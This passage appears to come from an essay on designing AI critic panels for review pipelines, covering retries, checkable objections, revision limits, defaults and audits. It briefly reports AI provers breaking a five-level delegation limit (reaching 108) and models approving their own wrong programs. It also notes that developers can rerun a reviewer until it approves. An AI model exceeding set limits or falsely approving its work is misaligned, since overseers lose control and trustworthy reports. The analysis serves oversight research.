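Missing verdicts add up when several critics must approve. If each of three critics independently fails to answer 5% of the time, 14% of reviews will lack at least one verdict. Rerunning a failed critic once reduces that to 0.7%. Rerunning works for occasional faults but would probably not have helped *Viva La Vida*, where the same critic failed 10 times out of 12. A critic that normally fails 5% of the time has a 0.25% chance of failing on two given reviews in a row, so two consecutive failures are a good reason to alert someone.

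Xu and colleagues give direct evidence that confusing the two outcomes is harmful, but they don't test the remedy they propose. Some evaluations already distinguish the two outcomes. In *OpenProblemBench* (2026), four models review each attempt at an open problem, and a review counts as "incomplete" if the evaluator lacks the evidence to decide. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one First Proof problem because OpenAI's service kept timing out, and Abouzaid and colleagues reported this as a technical issue.

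A model that can decline to answer may do so too often, so developers have to decide how to score it. In its October test, First Proof scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave zero for no submission. With −1 for a wrong proof and 1 for a correct one, a system gains on average by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Other systems solved all five that it declined, though Siege might have failed if it had tried. Developers could score a critic the same way, with a larger penalty for whichever error does more harm.

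### Objections that someone can check

An objection is more useful if another reviewer can test it without repeating the whole review. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, require a critic to supply a "witness", such as a counterexample or a specific mistake in the algebra. A panel of other models then decides whether the witness supports the objection. If the panel is not unanimous, a person either decides or leaves the matter unresolved.

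They tried this on mathematical questions with eight models, and compared the models' rulings on objections with rulings by people with advanced degrees. Even GPT-3.5, much weaker than most of the models under test, usually agreed with the human judges. Replacing the people with any one of the models hardly changed the final rankings. A weak model can therefore be a useful judge of a narrow objection even if it couldn't answer the question itself.

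The rule could reduce false rejections, because a critic could no longer block work with a vague complaint. It applies the same kind of check on invented flaws that DeepSeek used in training to the decision itself. But an answer that survives may still contain an error that no critic could pin down. Marro and colleagues partly address this by also letting a critic object that an answer omits a crucial step, if the critic identifies the gap. That objection would have applied to the unsupported claim in ProofCouncil's eighth proof. The rule is less suitable for research proposals, where a critic may have no short way to demonstrate a serious doubt.

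Checkable feedback also helps a generator improve its work. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 translate reasoning problems into logic programs. A solver ran each program, and the model then read the output and either revised or accepted the program, up to a fixed number of revisions. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them.

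The improvement was mostly in errors the solver could detect. On three sets of puzzles, the number of final programs with syntax errors fell from 360 to 18, while the number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose slightly, from 117 to 127. The solver could not detect when a program misrepresented the puzzle. The models also approved some of these wrong answers, which made up from 5% of approved outputs for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.

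Objections also have to stay attached to the work they concern. *Viva La Vida* saved short results from proofs and reviews in a library, and 24 of the 93 results it added came from reviews of rejected proofs. One reviewer had corrected an author's calculation, which gave 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored the correction as an established result, without recording that it came from a refutation. About 12% of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one result from such reviews, though Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this caused harm.

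### When to stop, and who decides next

The retry arithmetic can help set a limit on resubmissions. Suppose that 80% of outputs are correct and the generator resubmits rejected ones unchanged to the three critics in the table. If the critics approve an output in the first round, the odds that it is correct are about 171 to 1. Each earlier rejection reduces those odds by about a third, so they are 9.6 to 1 for an output approved in the eighth round and 6.3 to 1 for one approved in the ninth. If accepting a wrong output does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the loss-ratio threshold requires odds of at least 9 to 1, so the pipeline should stop after eight rounds. If only 10% of outputs are correct, the odds after a first-round approval are just 4.8 to 1, which is already below the threshold.

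The best limit on revision rounds depends on whether the generator is making progress. In Ishay and Lee's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.45 revisions and reached 94% accuracy, while DeepSeek V3 averaged 5.43 and reached only 45%. Many rounds may therefore mean that the task is beyond the generator. But Schmitt and colleagues raised ProofCouncil's limit from 10 rounds to 200, and their review of its logs suggests that it solved some problems only after several rounds of criticism. They also found that it often kept patching one difficulty without getting closer to a proof. A limit on rounds without progress might therefore work better than a limit on all rounds, but neither study compared different limits on the same tasks.

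Developers should also test that a limit works. *Viva La Vida* was supposed to stop its provers from delegating work more than five levels deep. The limit held when GPT wrote the proofs, but Gemini's provers reached a depth of 108.

When a pipeline reaches its limit, somebody has to decide what to do with the disputed work. The team of rivals refers it to the user, and Marro and colleagues referred split verdicts to human judges, who spent about 90 hours on them. Neither study measured whether this improved decisions. In 30 of Isotopes AI's sessions, the system asked the user for missing information, such as another document. A person is probably most useful in these cases, since retrying could not have supplied the information. A person who receives only a request to approve may fall into the habits described earlier, so the request should include the objection, the generator's answer and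 the consequences of each choice.

The pipeline also needs a default in case nobody responds. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that belong to different people, under which software freezes suspicious work if the humans responsible fail to act. A freeze makes sense for a large payment, which someone can usually make later but may not be able to recover. But it could do serious harm if the agent was restoring a hospital's computer system.

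ProofCouncil's default was to submit an unapproved proof when it ran out of time. This made sense in the June test, which did not penalise wrong answers, and it gained a correct solution. Under the October scoring, it would make sense only if the proof was more likely right than wrong. A developer changing a payroll program could run the new version on a copy of last month's data while the old one continues to pay people. None of these systems was tested with different defaults, so the case for choosing a default by how easily it can be reversed rests mainly on calculating the possible losses and on experience in other fields.

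### Auditing what the critic rejects

An audit that samples only approved work cannot find false rejections. Isotopes AI could have asked an independent accountant to examine the first version from 100 of the 392 sessions in which critics intervened. That sample would have been enough to estimate the share of first versions that needed no correction to within about ten percentage points. If the share was high, customers were paying for unnecessary retries.

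Developers can audit a reviewer for both kinds of error when experts have already judged the work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used First Proof's referee reports to build a test for automated proof checkers. It measures what share of the real errors a checker finds and what share of the errors it reports are real. The test includes only proofs the referees agreed on, which makes the expert judgments more reliable but leaves out the borderline cases where critics may have the most trouble.

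Expert judgement is expensive, so a developer may have to combine a small sample of real decisions with seeded errors and sound work. The sample should include proposals that the generator abandoned after an objection. Otherwise the audit will miss cases where the generator gave way to a mistaken objection.

### Which institutional lessons carry over

Some lessons depend on the voting rule and apply no matter who votes. A proof in *Viva La Vida* needed every approval, as Oakland's jobs programme did. The Polish Sejm of 1652 is an even closer parallel. Its marshal honoured the objection of a deputy who had left, and *Viva La Vida* similarly counted an error message as a vote.

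The internet engineers' demand for reasons also applies here, as does the lesson of the *Challenger* launch that whoever makes the final decision has to know about any objections.

Madison's reliance on rival ambitions is harder to apply to AI critics, which have no careers to defend. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe their agents as having "opposing incentives", but these incentives are only instructions from one company. Using models from several companies probably helps, as GPT's disagreement with Gemini suggests. But Xu and colleagues note that they cannot separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of asking twice.

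A critic has nothing at stake, so the reason for giving people vetoes to protect their rights doesn't apply to it. A developer may need to give a veto to the person whose money or data is at stake, even if every critic approves.

Developers can also erase a reviewer's memory, replace the reviewer in the middle of a dispute or run the same case a hundred times, none of which any constitution allows. These powers make errors easier to measure, but they also let a developer rerun a case until a reviewer approves. The pipeline should therefore record every verdict, not just the last one.
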